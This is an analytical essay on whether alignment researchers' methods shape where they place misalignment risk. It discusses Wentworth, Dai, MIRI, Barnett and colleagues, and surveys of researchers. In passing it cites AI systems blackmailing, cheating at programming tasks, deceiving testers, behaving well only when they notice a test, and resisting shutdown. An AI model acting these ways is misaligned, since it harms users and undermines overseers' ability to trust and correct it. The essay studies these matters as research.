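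Skill may also be the wrong explanation. One critic notes that dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already work on alignment, and that on Wentworth's account most of them must be streetlighting too. Wentworth's evidence that physicists do better comes from people he met, such as those at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. People who attend a theory conference have already chosen to work on theoretical problems, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what other physicists would do. Even if skill explains what newcomers can work on, it wouldn't explain where they think the danger lies.

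### Companies and the theories that suit them

Wentworth's remaining explanation is about belief from the start. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy, perhaps as political cover or perhaps because he is worried and prone to fooling himself. He consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's theory can be stretched to allow that racing is sometimes good. The executive makes the second theory official, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than the original.

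The story is hypothetical, but even a reviewer who thought the post did more harm than good agrees that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. These incentives differ from tractability bias. The executive likes the theory because it lets him carry on, and he would like it just as much if nobody could test it. His incentives should also make him underrate both *p* and *q*, since a danger from the company's next product is at least as awkward for business as one from a later superintelligence. The story is a reason to distrust optimism from company staff, but it doesn't explain why they would place the peak early.

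Company hiring may also affect what people work on. Another commenter suggests that companies hire very good engineers for their safety teams, and that these engineers can make immediate progress on well-defined problems without thinking much about which problems matter for superintelligence.

### Problems that leaders cannot see

Wei Dai (2025) makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow a system's release until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without solving it. His examples of legible problems include AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says that it wants to exterminate humanity.

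Dai expects illegible problems, meaning those that leaders can't see, to be harder for researchers and funders to see too, so fewer people work on them. This could distort beliefs as well as funding, because somebody who has never understood a danger will leave it out of her estimate of *q*. He also argues that solving legible problems can do harm, because it removes a reason to delay powerful AI and so leaves less time for the illegible ones. He concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

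Wentworth found this close to his own view, but he worries more about work on legible problems making illegible ones worse, which he thinks happens often. His main example is training models on human ratings of their answers.

Many commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out in late 2025 that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down over a poor document describing how its model should behave, and concluded that improving the document would make the model safer without speeding anything up. Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release.

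The dispute matters because solving a legible problem has opposite effects depending on whether leaders would wait for a solution. If they would, the unsolved problem harms nobody in the meantime, and solving it mainly ends the wait. Otherwise, solving it prevents harm without speeding anything up. Suppose the work raises humanity's chance of survival by 3 percentage points if leaders would have gone ahead anyway, and lowers it by 9 points if they would have waited. It then does more harm than good when the chance that they would have waited is above 25 percent. Dai's conclusion can therefore hold even if leaders would not always wait, but only if the lost time is valuable.

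Another objection is that the more legible problems may also be the more important ones. One commenter asked for examples of illegible problems and suspected that people had neglected many of them for good reason, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Dai later published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible, some of which had become more legible over time. Another commenter thinks the best time to work on a danger is just before AI becomes capable of it. By then researchers can demonstrate the danger in experiments, which makes it easier to see and study. If that is right, researchers will tend to work on the more visible dangers even when nobody is biased.

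It is also unclear which problems count as legible. One commenter suggests that researchers who experiment on current models see the problems they work on as illegible to executives, and cites a 2023 talk in which Shlegeris explained how he chooses what to work on. As the commenter interprets the talk, Shlegeris looks for problems that companies aren't addressing yet but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI. If that is right, he and Dai are both trying to work on neglected problems but disagree about what leaders will come to understand on their own.

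Dai anticipates the reply that legible problems may be prerequisites for less legible ones. He attributes this view to Christiano, who defended training on human ratings as a way to build knowledge and skills for aligning stronger systems. Dai responds by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

### What experiments on weaker systems can show about stronger ones

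Christiano's reply works only if lessons from current models carry over to later ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one way researchers look for such lessons. They create toy settings in which real models misbehave, then study how easily misalignment arises and which remedies work. The misbehaving models are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other convenient species that biologists study. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, values them because researchers can try a method on them, watch it fail and improve it.

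Researchers have good reasons to expect some findings about weak models to carry over to stronger ones. If developers build stronger systems with much the same training methods, whatever made a weak model deceptive may also affect its successors. People will eventually have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are, and researchers can already imitate this problem on a small scale by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for this kind of supervision had worked better than he expected.

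How much we can learn about superintelligence from an experiment depends on how likely its result would be if the method being tested would later fail on superintelligence. Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims would pass a test on current models 90 percent of the time if it will work on superintelligence and 60 percent of the time if it won't. A pass then multiplies the odds that it will work by 1.5, and a failure divides them by four. But if the method would pass 90 percent of the time in either case, the result is no evidence about superintelligence, although it may still be good news about the model tested.

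Some results would show that lessons don't carry over. Supervision might get steadily worse as the gap between the weak and strong models widens. Methods might keep failing on each new generation of models after their inventors predicted they would work. Or models might behave well only when they recognise they are being tested. Researchers who recorded their predictions before each new generation would gradually find out how far their results could be trusted.

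Even a perfect record would leave some doubt about what happens when AI becomes more powerful than humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects misalignment to be particularly likely at that transition, because AI will then be able to do many more things, including hide its actions. Measurements made entirely before the transition could show a smooth trend and still miss a change that occurs during it. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about testing, although Amodei runs a company whose safety work depends heavily on experiments.

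### Which parts of the charge survive

About a year after Wentworth's post appeared, LessWrong users disagreed about it in the forum's annual review. One gave it −4, saying that it got checkable facts wrong and was mostly a complaint that other researchers don't share its author's taste for physics-like approaches. Another dismissed it as "armchair psychologizing". A third gave it +4 and found its accounts of flinching and recruitment insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem. The reviewer who gave −4 also accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, so the two sides disagree about how often researchers choose the wrong problems because they favour ones that yield results.

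The charge that empirical researchers have come to believe the danger is where they work has much less support. Three of the best-known say the hardest part will come with systems beyond today's. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans. Greenblatt says a lot of things start to break down once models are qualitatively very superhuman.

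These statements are about difficulty. Someone could consistently think that superintelligence is the hardest system to align but that early AI is more likely to kill everyone, perhaps because they expect excellent AI help by the time superintelligence arrives. Three prominent people may also differ from the junior researchers Wentworth has in mind, who never consider the question. Still, the statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that experimenters generally forget about the systems they can't test.

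Experience with current models has made some people less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, partly because current models are more aligned than he expected. If ease of study made people overestimate danger, these estimates should not have fallen so far.

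People who succeed with the systems they can test may become too confident about the ones they can't, and that mistake would fit these cases better. If a researcher keeps *p* at 10 percent but lowers *q* from 40 percent to 5, the early share of the risk rises from 22 percent to 69, even though she thinks early systems are no more dangerous than before. Her new estimate is justified if results on current models carry over to superintelligence, but otherwise it is badly wrong. Neither Garriga-Alonso nor Dalrymple has been shown to make this mistake, but empirical researchers have more reason to take this form of the charge seriously than any other, because their own successes could lead them to make it.

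## Examining the charge against theorists

Theorists have had few successes that could make them overconfident about superintelligence. Their critics suspect them of the opposite mistake of overestimating *q* because superintelligence is the kind of system that argument and mathematics are most useful for studying.

A theorem about rational choice applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions, such as having consistent preferences over every possible outcome. Neither people nor existing AI systems satisfy them. AIXI, an idealised agent that MIRI studied, would need unlimited computing power because it considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Somebody who spends years studying such agents may come to picture future AI as flawlessly pursuing a fixed goal, which is frightening if the goal is even slightly wrong. Her high estimate of *q* would then come from her model's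 assumptions and not from anything she had learned about AI.

One forum commenter recalls a friend in graduate school who wrote down axioms for an idealised version of some problems in field theory and showed that any theory obeying them would have many useful properties. His adviser then pointed out that only the trivial theory obeyed the axioms, so the proofs, even if correct, didn't apply to anything he wanted to study.

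Theorists don't need to assume that AI will be perfectly rational, however. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares starts from developers' goal of building AI that can bring about specific results over long periods despite surprises. He argues that a system able to do this will behave as though it cares about outcomes, whatever is going on inside it. That is a much weaker assumption than AIXI's, but it leaves open which outcomes the system would care about, and most of the dispute is about that.

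### Weak feedback and stalled agendas

Theorists can find out through mathematics that they are wrong about some things. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let its operators shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do so. Researchers can learn from a failure like that, but it doesn't show whether future AI will resemble the agent in the formula, and if it won't, they may not find out for years.

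A commenter under Soares's essay illustrates this with the Wright brothers, who began with the published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong and collected their own. They solved steering quickly once they had a glider capable enough to practise on. The commenter imagines "airplane control researchers" who insisted on solving steering before anybody improved the aircraft. A defender of Soares replied that people understand language models far less well than the Wrights understood flight. This lack of understanding is a good reason to want more theory, but it is also a reason to doubt theories that nobody has been able to check.

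Theorists at MIRI did not reject experiments. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay explaining the organisation's research, describes extensive testing as essential but not sufficient. It argues that developers also need to understand why a system's search for solutions should turn up only acceptable ones. Without experiments, though, researchers may find it hard to know when a line of theory has stopped being useful.

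The critic of Wentworth who blamed stubbornness as well as streetlighting had such cases in mind, and points to the leading alignment researchers of 2018, many of whose agendas have since made little progress. The critic also thinks that researchers once spent about 30 percent of their time on decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose, and should not have. By contrast, Redwood Research gave up on interpretability after concluding that explaining enough of a model's thinking was too hard and that other plans looked viable.

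People raised this worry with MIRI early on. In a 2013 forum discussion, one critic asked how MIRI would get everybody to stop if it later decided that the research was doing harm. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether the real concern was that inertia or cognitive dissonance would keep MIRI committed to its mission. He doubted that even Yudkowsky was self-confident enough to go ahead with an AI of his own design if evidence mounted that it would probably turn out badly.

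When MIRI announced new research directions in 2018, it described them as new angles on the same sort of problem and warned that anyone unexcited by its older work probably wouldn't like the new work either. This could be loyalty to a failing programme, but MIRI had also changed its methods to include software and experiments. Five years later, Soares wrote that he no longer thought it feasible to finish alignment research before more powerful AI arrived, barring some uncharacteristically brilliant theoretical success. MIRI may have taken too long to reach that conclusion, but it did eventually stop relying on its old plan.

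### Recruiting mathematicians

The same critic thinks MIRI concentrated on decision theory partly because of hiring. As the critic understands it, MIRI's leaders around 2012 believed that a good outcome required solving several problems, and decision theory was the one they could best hire researchers for. The critic asks for corrections to the 30 percent figure.

MIRI's own statements support part of the story. MIRI (2013) explained why it would spend only a minority of its research budget on strategy, meaning the analysis of AI risk and how to reduce it. The rest would go to "Friendly AI", its term for AI that is reliably good for humanity. MIRI said that few people could do valuable strategy research and that newcomers struggled to catch up because insiders had not clearly written up most of their analysis. It also believed that it had a comparative advantage in the technical work and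 that mathematics would get academic "traction" more easily.

In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser was delighted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had read and commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of its publication. On a forum, Muehlhauser gave a reason for doing technical research that was closer to the critic's, writing that it was better than forecasting or philosophy at attracting the attention of the smartest young people in the world.

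The workshops did attract people. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports 227 serious applications between June and December of that year. MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising so far, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. It had had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) describes people who agreed that the problem looked important but wanted to know what they and their students could do about it. Both researchers MIRI hired in 2014 came through the workshops, and recruiting more researchers was one of its main goals for 2015.

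However, these statements compare mathematics with strategy research, so they don't show that MIRI preferred decision theory to other mathematical problems because it was easier to hire for. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a speaker from MIRI also gives two reasons unrelated to hiring. The speaker says that somebody had to start making technical progress because nobody else would, and that they expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work.

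In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger says MIRI was interested in decision theory in particular because puzzles about coordination and counterfactuals (what would have happened had an agent chosen differently) reveal gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. MIRI wanted to fill those gaps so that developers would better understand what they were building. It wasn't trying to make AI follow a particular decision theory. *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* lists choosing the best available action as one of five big open problems and describes MIRI's ideal researcher as someone who works toward solving all of alignment instead of taking up whatever looks interesting.

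MIRI was open about its practical reasons in 2013, so there is no need to assume that it was hiding others, even though an organisation would naturally rather give intellectual reasons for its work than admit to choosing it for convenience. The critic is right that the chance to recruit helped persuade MIRI to concentrate on mathematics. The more specific claim that this was why it chose decision theory is unconfirmed, as is the 30 percent figure.

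### The charge that the arguments are untestable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the theorists' beliefs directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book predicts that AI trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from people's and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Because this is a claim about what existing training methods produce, Barnett and colleagues expected evidence from models trained that way, but they found parables and analogies. The chapter that makes the main case includes an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and a longer story about an imaginary AI company.

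Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for a demonstration of an unfriendly superintelligence. Successful predictions about weaker systems could lend the theory some credibility. The nearest thing they found was a list of six kinds of misbehaviour in the book's online supplement, including a Claude model attempting blackmail, another Claude model cheating at programming tasks, and chatbots driving users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human, and that such behaviour is rare.

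A commenter objected that alien preferences are a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster. If so, showing that AI motives are humanlike would not show that they are safe. Barnett and colleagues answer one version of this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest at one point that they favour enhancing human intelligence, and anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should presumably accept AI that is morally similar to them. This answers Yudkowsky and Soares, but not someone who fears both superintelligent humans and superintelligent AI.

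Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's central analogy. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans ended up wanting things like ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target in a similar way. But evolution can only change the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, which Barnett and colleagues think is closer to how a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree. Defenders of the analogy say it only has to show that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce a mind that wants it. On that reading, the analogy shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is nearly certain.

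The harshest form of the charge against theorists is the authors' claim that the book's method is closer to theology than to science. They say it reasons at length about idealised, immensely powerful beings that don't exist and arrives at a prophecy of the end of the world. The authors also have a stake in the outcome, because they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and should probably close if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. They begin the essay by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. This stake is a reason to check the essay carefully, but it doesn't strengthen the book's evidence.

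### Predictions about the years before a catastrophe

Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, after MIRI announced that it would campaign to halt frontier AI development. He believed several people at MIRI saw a greater than 80 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity this century unless the world paused. His own estimate was below 20 percent. He objected that MIRI rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could tell in time whether its theory was right.

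Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Commenters defended this with examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. A person who can't predict a single move by a strong chess program can still be sure of losing to it. Barnett agreed that such cases exist, but said people have strong evidence about where chemical reactions end up and nothing comparable for AI. He also asked why anyone should picture the future as a game between one AI and all of humanity, and what would count as winning it.

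Another commenter proposed a fairer standard. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can usually say where observers will see it as it approaches. Likewise, theorists needn't forecast everything about the coming years, but their theory should imply something about those years that rival theories do not.

By this standard MIRI's record is poor. A commenter in the same discussion says that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and dismissed neural networks. Barnett and colleagues add that he and Soares didn't anticipate language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. These mistakes are mostly about the way powerful AI would arrive, so they don't refute the claim that a superintelligence would be lethal, but they make it harder to accept that claim on the theorists' authority.

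Yudkowsky and Soares also have to be consistent about what current models show. They say that a friendly answer is weak evidence about an AI's motives, because developers train models until they give friendly answers. Yet they count misbehaviour as evidence for their view. Treating the two differently can be justified. If a model with alien drives would misbehave in 10 percent of tests and a model with decent drives in 5 percent, one misbehaviour doubles the odds that the drives are alien, while a good result lowers them by only about 5 percent.

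But the good results are still evidence, and if the tests are independent, about 13 of them offset one misbehaviour. Whether current models support the theory therefore depends on how often they misbehave and how often each side expected them to. Nobody can calculate this with real numbers until the theorists say what rate of misbehaviour their view implies, so Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for that rate.

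### The theorists' replies

One reply is that people discovered the problem by thinking about it. Long before anybody could run a relevant experiment, theorists had argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. In one forum discussion, a participant couldn't see how anyone worried about AI could fail to value the theory that had established the worry. Their opponent expected experiments to earn most of the credit for reducing the risk, but agreed that early writers had made a big impact by drawing attention to it. He or she was much less impressed by MIRI's later attempts at solutions. The exchange suggests that argument has a better record of finding dangers than of removing them, and an estimate of *q* relies mainly on finding them.

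Arguments can also be evidence. A commenter under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says that if he can think of a way for an AI to deceive the people training it, he has reason to worry that a more capable AI would think of it too. He adds that when researchers produce such behaviour in experiments, sceptics dismiss it as artificial. Critics who ask for experiments should say beforehand which results would change their minds, as theorists should.

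Theorists also say that nobody has run the decisive test because nobody would survive its failure. This is a good answer to the charge that the test's absence shows bias, since it would be absent whether or not theorists were biased. For the same reason, its absence doesn't support their estimates. The reply also covers only that final test, whereas Barnett and colleagues were asking about earlier ones.

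Yudkowsky argues in a list of reasons for pessimism that the earlier tests will miss a lot. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem comes about halfway through the order in which the alignment problems of superintelligence naturally appear, around half of them will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving their testers. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee all the deadly ones and find solutions that still worked when the problems arose naturally. Yudkowsky gets the figure of a half by assuming ignorance about the order and offers no measurement of it.

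Parts of this argument are testable. Yudkowsky expects some problems to return in stronger systems after a first patch suppresses them. He also expects that sudden gains in ability will break several safeguards at about the same time. If fixes usually held from one generation of models to the next, even after large jumps in ability, his view would lose support. He could still say that the worst problems appear only at the very end, but he would have to rely much more heavily on that claim.

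Soares gives three reasons to expect current approaches to fail. The last is that a theory tested in the laboratory must work the first time it really matters. Another is that people who understand an AI well enough to align it will also see how to make it more capable, probably sooner. If he is right about this, research into how models work should be speeding up AI development before it does much for alignment, and outsiders could check whether that is happening.

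His remaining reason is that officials won't be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He imagines one company saying that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI can't yet deceive people, and a third that it will get its AIs to solve alignment. Without a mature science of how AI thinks, a regulator has no good way to judge between them. But an official who can't evaluate a company's safety plan would also struggle to evaluate a theorist's argument that all such plans will fail.

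### Whether hiring explains the fear

MIRI's hiring can't have caused its founders' fear of superintelligence, which is much older. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had become involved twenty-one years earlier, more than a decade before the workshops. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that MIRI had aimed to move to technical research for about ten years, so even its interest in that work came before the recruits.

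The theorists' fear of superintelligence also outlasted their technical work on it. Soares concluded in his 2023 essay that people should call on the world to "stop entirely" instead of asking for a pause to do more alignment research. MIRI then turned from technical research to advocacy, and he and Yudkowsky published their book in 2025. If they had feared superintelligence because it suited their mathematics, they should have become less afraid once they no longer expected the mathematics to help. Other motives could have sustained the belief, since it is hard to retract something one has said in public for twenty years, and a campaign against AI needs an alarming message. But neither motive depends on how easy superintelligence is to study.

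The hiring story is more plausible for the people MIRI recruited, some of whom may have come for the mathematics and picked up the beliefs afterwards. In an early debate about MIRI's work on logic, a critic suggested that clever people might agree with Yudkowsky even if he was wrong, because he was personally impressive, the problems were interesting, and working on them gave people a community. If many theorists were persuaded for these reasons, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Soares, the most prominent person to come through MIRI's workshops, doesn't fit this pattern very well. According to MIRI, he used its list of recommended courses to learn the mathematics he needed to attend a workshop, so he seems to have cared about the problem before he learned the mathematics.

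The evidence for tractability bias in the strict sense is therefore about as weak for theorists as for empirical researchers. Theorists found superintelligence easy to argue about but extremely hard to make progress on, and the best-known became more pessimistic as their research stalled. Critics have better evidence that MIRI chose mathematics partly for the attention and recruits it would bring, and that theorists have held very confident views without saying what would count against those views.

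Theorists may also have inferred too much from failure, as empirical researchers may from success. Suppose a theorist puts *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 40, spends ten years failing to solve alignment, and raises *q* to 90. The early share of the risk falls from 22 percent to 11, although she has learned nothing new about early systems. Her failure justifies such a change only if she would probably have succeeded had the problem been easier. If a small group would fail 99 percent of the time at a nearly impossible problem and 90 percent of the time at a merely difficult one, its failure multiplies the odds that the problem is nearly impossible by only 1.1. Yudkowsky cites MIRI's failure to design an agent that accepts being shut down, but as one of more than forty points, so his pessimism probably doesn't depend on it. In any case, MIRI's lack of progress is only weak evidence about *q*, because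 a few dozen people would probably have failed even if the problem were merely difficult.

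## Finding out which came first, the method or the belief

People may choose a subfield because of what they already fear, so it would not by itself show tractability bias if most empirical researchers expected risk to peak early and most theorists expected it to peak late. To tell whether their work had changed their beliefs, one would have to know how each group came to hold its view.

### How different histories produce the same result

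Researchers could come to share the usual view of their subfield through sorting (choosing a subfield because of what they already believe) or influence (changing their beliefs because of the subfield they work in). Attrition can also change the balance of opinion among those who stay.

Suppose 100 people enter AI safety, half of whom believe misalignment risk peaks early and half late. In the sorting case, 80 percent of each half join the subfield that matches their belief. Empirical research gets 40 people who believe the risk peaks early and 10 who believe it peaks late, and theory gets the reverse.

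In the influence case, people join subfields at random, and each subfield starts with 25 people of each view. Then 60 percent of those who disagree with their subfield's usual view, or 15 people in each subfield, convert to it. The totals are again 40 and 10 in empirical research and 10 and 40 in theory. Thirty people have changed their minds, compared with none in the sorting case, but a survey at the end would give the same results in both cases.

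Now suppose that half the theorists in the sorting case leave, regardless of their view, perhaps because they have no visible results, like Alice in Wentworth's story. That leaves 5 theorists who place the peak early and 20 who place it late. Of the 75 people still in the field, 45 place the peak early, so the share who hold that view has risen from 50 to 60 percent even though nobody changed their mind.

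| Case | Empirical researchers (early / late) | Theorists (early / late) | People who changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 0 |
| Influence | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 30 |
| Sorting, then half the theorists leave | 40 / 10 | 5 / 20 | 0 |

Attrition alone could produce the whole pattern. Even if people joined subfields at random and never changed their views, a subfield that started evenly split would have a four-to-one majority for its usual view after three quarters of the dissenters left.

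The difference matters to anyone who counts researchers' opinions, because if methods influence beliefs, what the field believes depends partly on which jobs exist. If 80 of the 100 places had been in empirical research, 68 people would have ended up placing the peak early, even though only 50 did when they entered. A funder who paid for more empirical jobs would see worry about early systems spread, and might mistake this effect of hiring for new evidence about the danger.

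Influence isn't always bias, however. Some of the 15 converts in empirical research may have seen experiments that gave them good reason to worry about early systems. Sorting doesn't rule out bias either. A good programmer reading about AI risk for the first time may find the dangers she could write code against more believable, so her existing skills may lead her to settle on an early peak before she applies for any job.

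### Tests that could separate them

The most direct test would be to record people's estimates of *p* and *q* before they enter a subfield and again several years later, including those who have left. An investigator would then need to check whether people moved towards the usual view of the subfield they joined, and whether new evidence justified the move. A training programme could go further and assign willing applicants to subfields at random. Their earlier beliefs would then not affect where they went, so any large gap that opened between the groups would have to come from the work, the colleagues or people leaving.

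If nobody recorded the earlier beliefs, an investigator could ask researchers who agree with their subfield to recall what they used to believe. In the influence case, 15 of the 40 people who hold the usual view are converts, so the chance that a random sample of ten of those 40 would include no converts is less than 1 percent. In the sorting case, the sample would certainly include none. The test's weakness is that people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

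People who change subfields can also help show whether the method or the belief came first. Someone who stops believing in a late peak and then leaves theory is an example of sorting, while someone who leaves theory for a better salary and stops believing in a late peak two years later looks more like a case of influence.

People whose beliefs run against their methods are counterexamples only to the strongest form of the charge, that a person's method completely determines what she believes. In the example, sorting and influence both leave ten such people in each subfield, and in both cases they arrived with their view and kept it.

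Another test is how people respond to new evidence. Before an experiment, members of both groups could estimate how likely each result would be if early systems were very dangerous and if they were not. Those estimates would determine how far each person should change her mind afterwards. Someone who moved much further than that when the result favoured her own subfield's view would show a bias, though it might come from loyalty to her earlier statements rather than from ease of study.

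### What surveys of researchers record

None of the surveys described here records both where researchers think misalignment risk is concentrated and which subfield they work in. Some compare specialists, but only on their total risk estimate or general level of concern. Others cover particular dangers or kinds of research but have no published comparison of experimenters and theorists.

Specialists in different fields can give very different estimates of AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of 550 people that Müller and Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. Those in the philosophy of AI and other very speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 20 percent, while those doing ordinary technical research on AI put it at around 7 percent. The post notes that the least speculative people might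 have thought the issue stupid and not replied, in which case the true gap may have been wider.

Among people who work on AI risk, the largest differences are between organisations. In May 2021, 44 of about 117 people answered a survey about the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The median answer was 30 percent. It was 70 percent among the five respondents from MIRI, which was then mainly a theoretical organisation, and 26 percent among those from OpenAI. This fits the idea that theorists are more worried, but five people is a very small sample, and MIRI attracted people who shared its founders' fears.

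A total estimate also doesn't show where the peak is. A researcher who puts *p* at 60 percent and *q* at 25 percent has a total of 70 percent, and early systems account for 86 percent of it. Another who puts *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 67 percent has the same total, but early systems account for only 14 percent of it. The MIRI respondents probably resembled the second researcher more than the first, given MIRI's publications, but their survey answers don't show this.

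*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. On the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and the other two groups averaged close to 3.

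However, safety researchers made up only 9.3 percent of the sample, or about ten people at most, and the majority came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field doesn't divide them into experimenters and theorists. He connects his results to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which considers the limit of very advanced ones. That distinction is close to the one between experimenters and theorists, but Field didn't ask people which approach they took or at what stage they expected a catastrophe.

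Field's results also show how hard it is to tell sorting from influence. People were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated if they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation.

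A survey in August 2020 came closer to asking about the peak. The organisers asked 135 safety and governance researchers how likely various scenarios were, supposing AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. In one scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The middle half of the answers for it ran from 5 to 20 percent, though at least one person gave 70 percent or more. Researchers disagreed about what kind of catastrophe to expect, but the published results don't show whether experimenters and theorists gave different answers.

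Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on which kinds of research they found promising. Respondents preferred interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) and were least enthusiastic about theory. They generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour interpretability and evaluations because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious.

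That is a version of the streetlight charge, but the three didn't test it in their survey. They also have an interest in the answer, since they work at AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches and expects most of them to fall into the unpopular theory category. One of their results is slight evidence against the charge. People who preferred smaller sums of money soon to larger sums later were a little more favourable to theory (a correlation of 0.19), but one would expect the opposite if impatience for results drew people to experiments. The correlation is weak, and they examined many others, so it may be due to chance.

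Another of their findings suggests that neither the method nor the belief always comes first. Researchers' answers to personality and moral questionnaires predicted their positions on various alignment questions better than chance. Personality scores stay fairly constant through life, so some of what people believe about alignment may come from temperaments they had long before they chose a subfield. A cautious person who likes to check things might become an experimenter and also distrust long arguments about superintelligence, without either causing the other.

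A newer survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk and answered in February of that year. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards wanting the community to put more effort into misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. The published results don't break these answers down by whether respondents do experiments or theory.

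A forecast's time frame also doesn't show at which stage of AI development the forecaster expects risk to peak. In the comments on the survey, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. Those ten years might include early transformative AI, superintelligence or both, so someone who expected risk to peak late could give the same number.

Asking a few well-informed people what each subfield believes would be a poor substitute for a survey. Berg and colleagues also asked researchers to predict the views of the rest of the community. The researchers were very accurate about which research directions others favoured, but wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years.

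### Whether beliefs change after people enter

The best sign that researchers' beliefs do change is the August 2020 survey, in which 69 percent of respondents said they gave a lower probability to the scenario of a single hostile AI than they had in their first year in the field. Sorting alone can't explain this, because their beliefs changed after they entered the field. But respondents were relying on memory, and some may have lowered their estimate only because they decided another catastrophe would happen first. The drop would be evidence that subfields influence beliefs only if it were larger among experimenters than among theorists, and the published results don't show whether it was.

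Reading and debate seem to change people's minds much less. Field gave each participant a short text, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern afterwards, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so he could have detected only a fairly large change.

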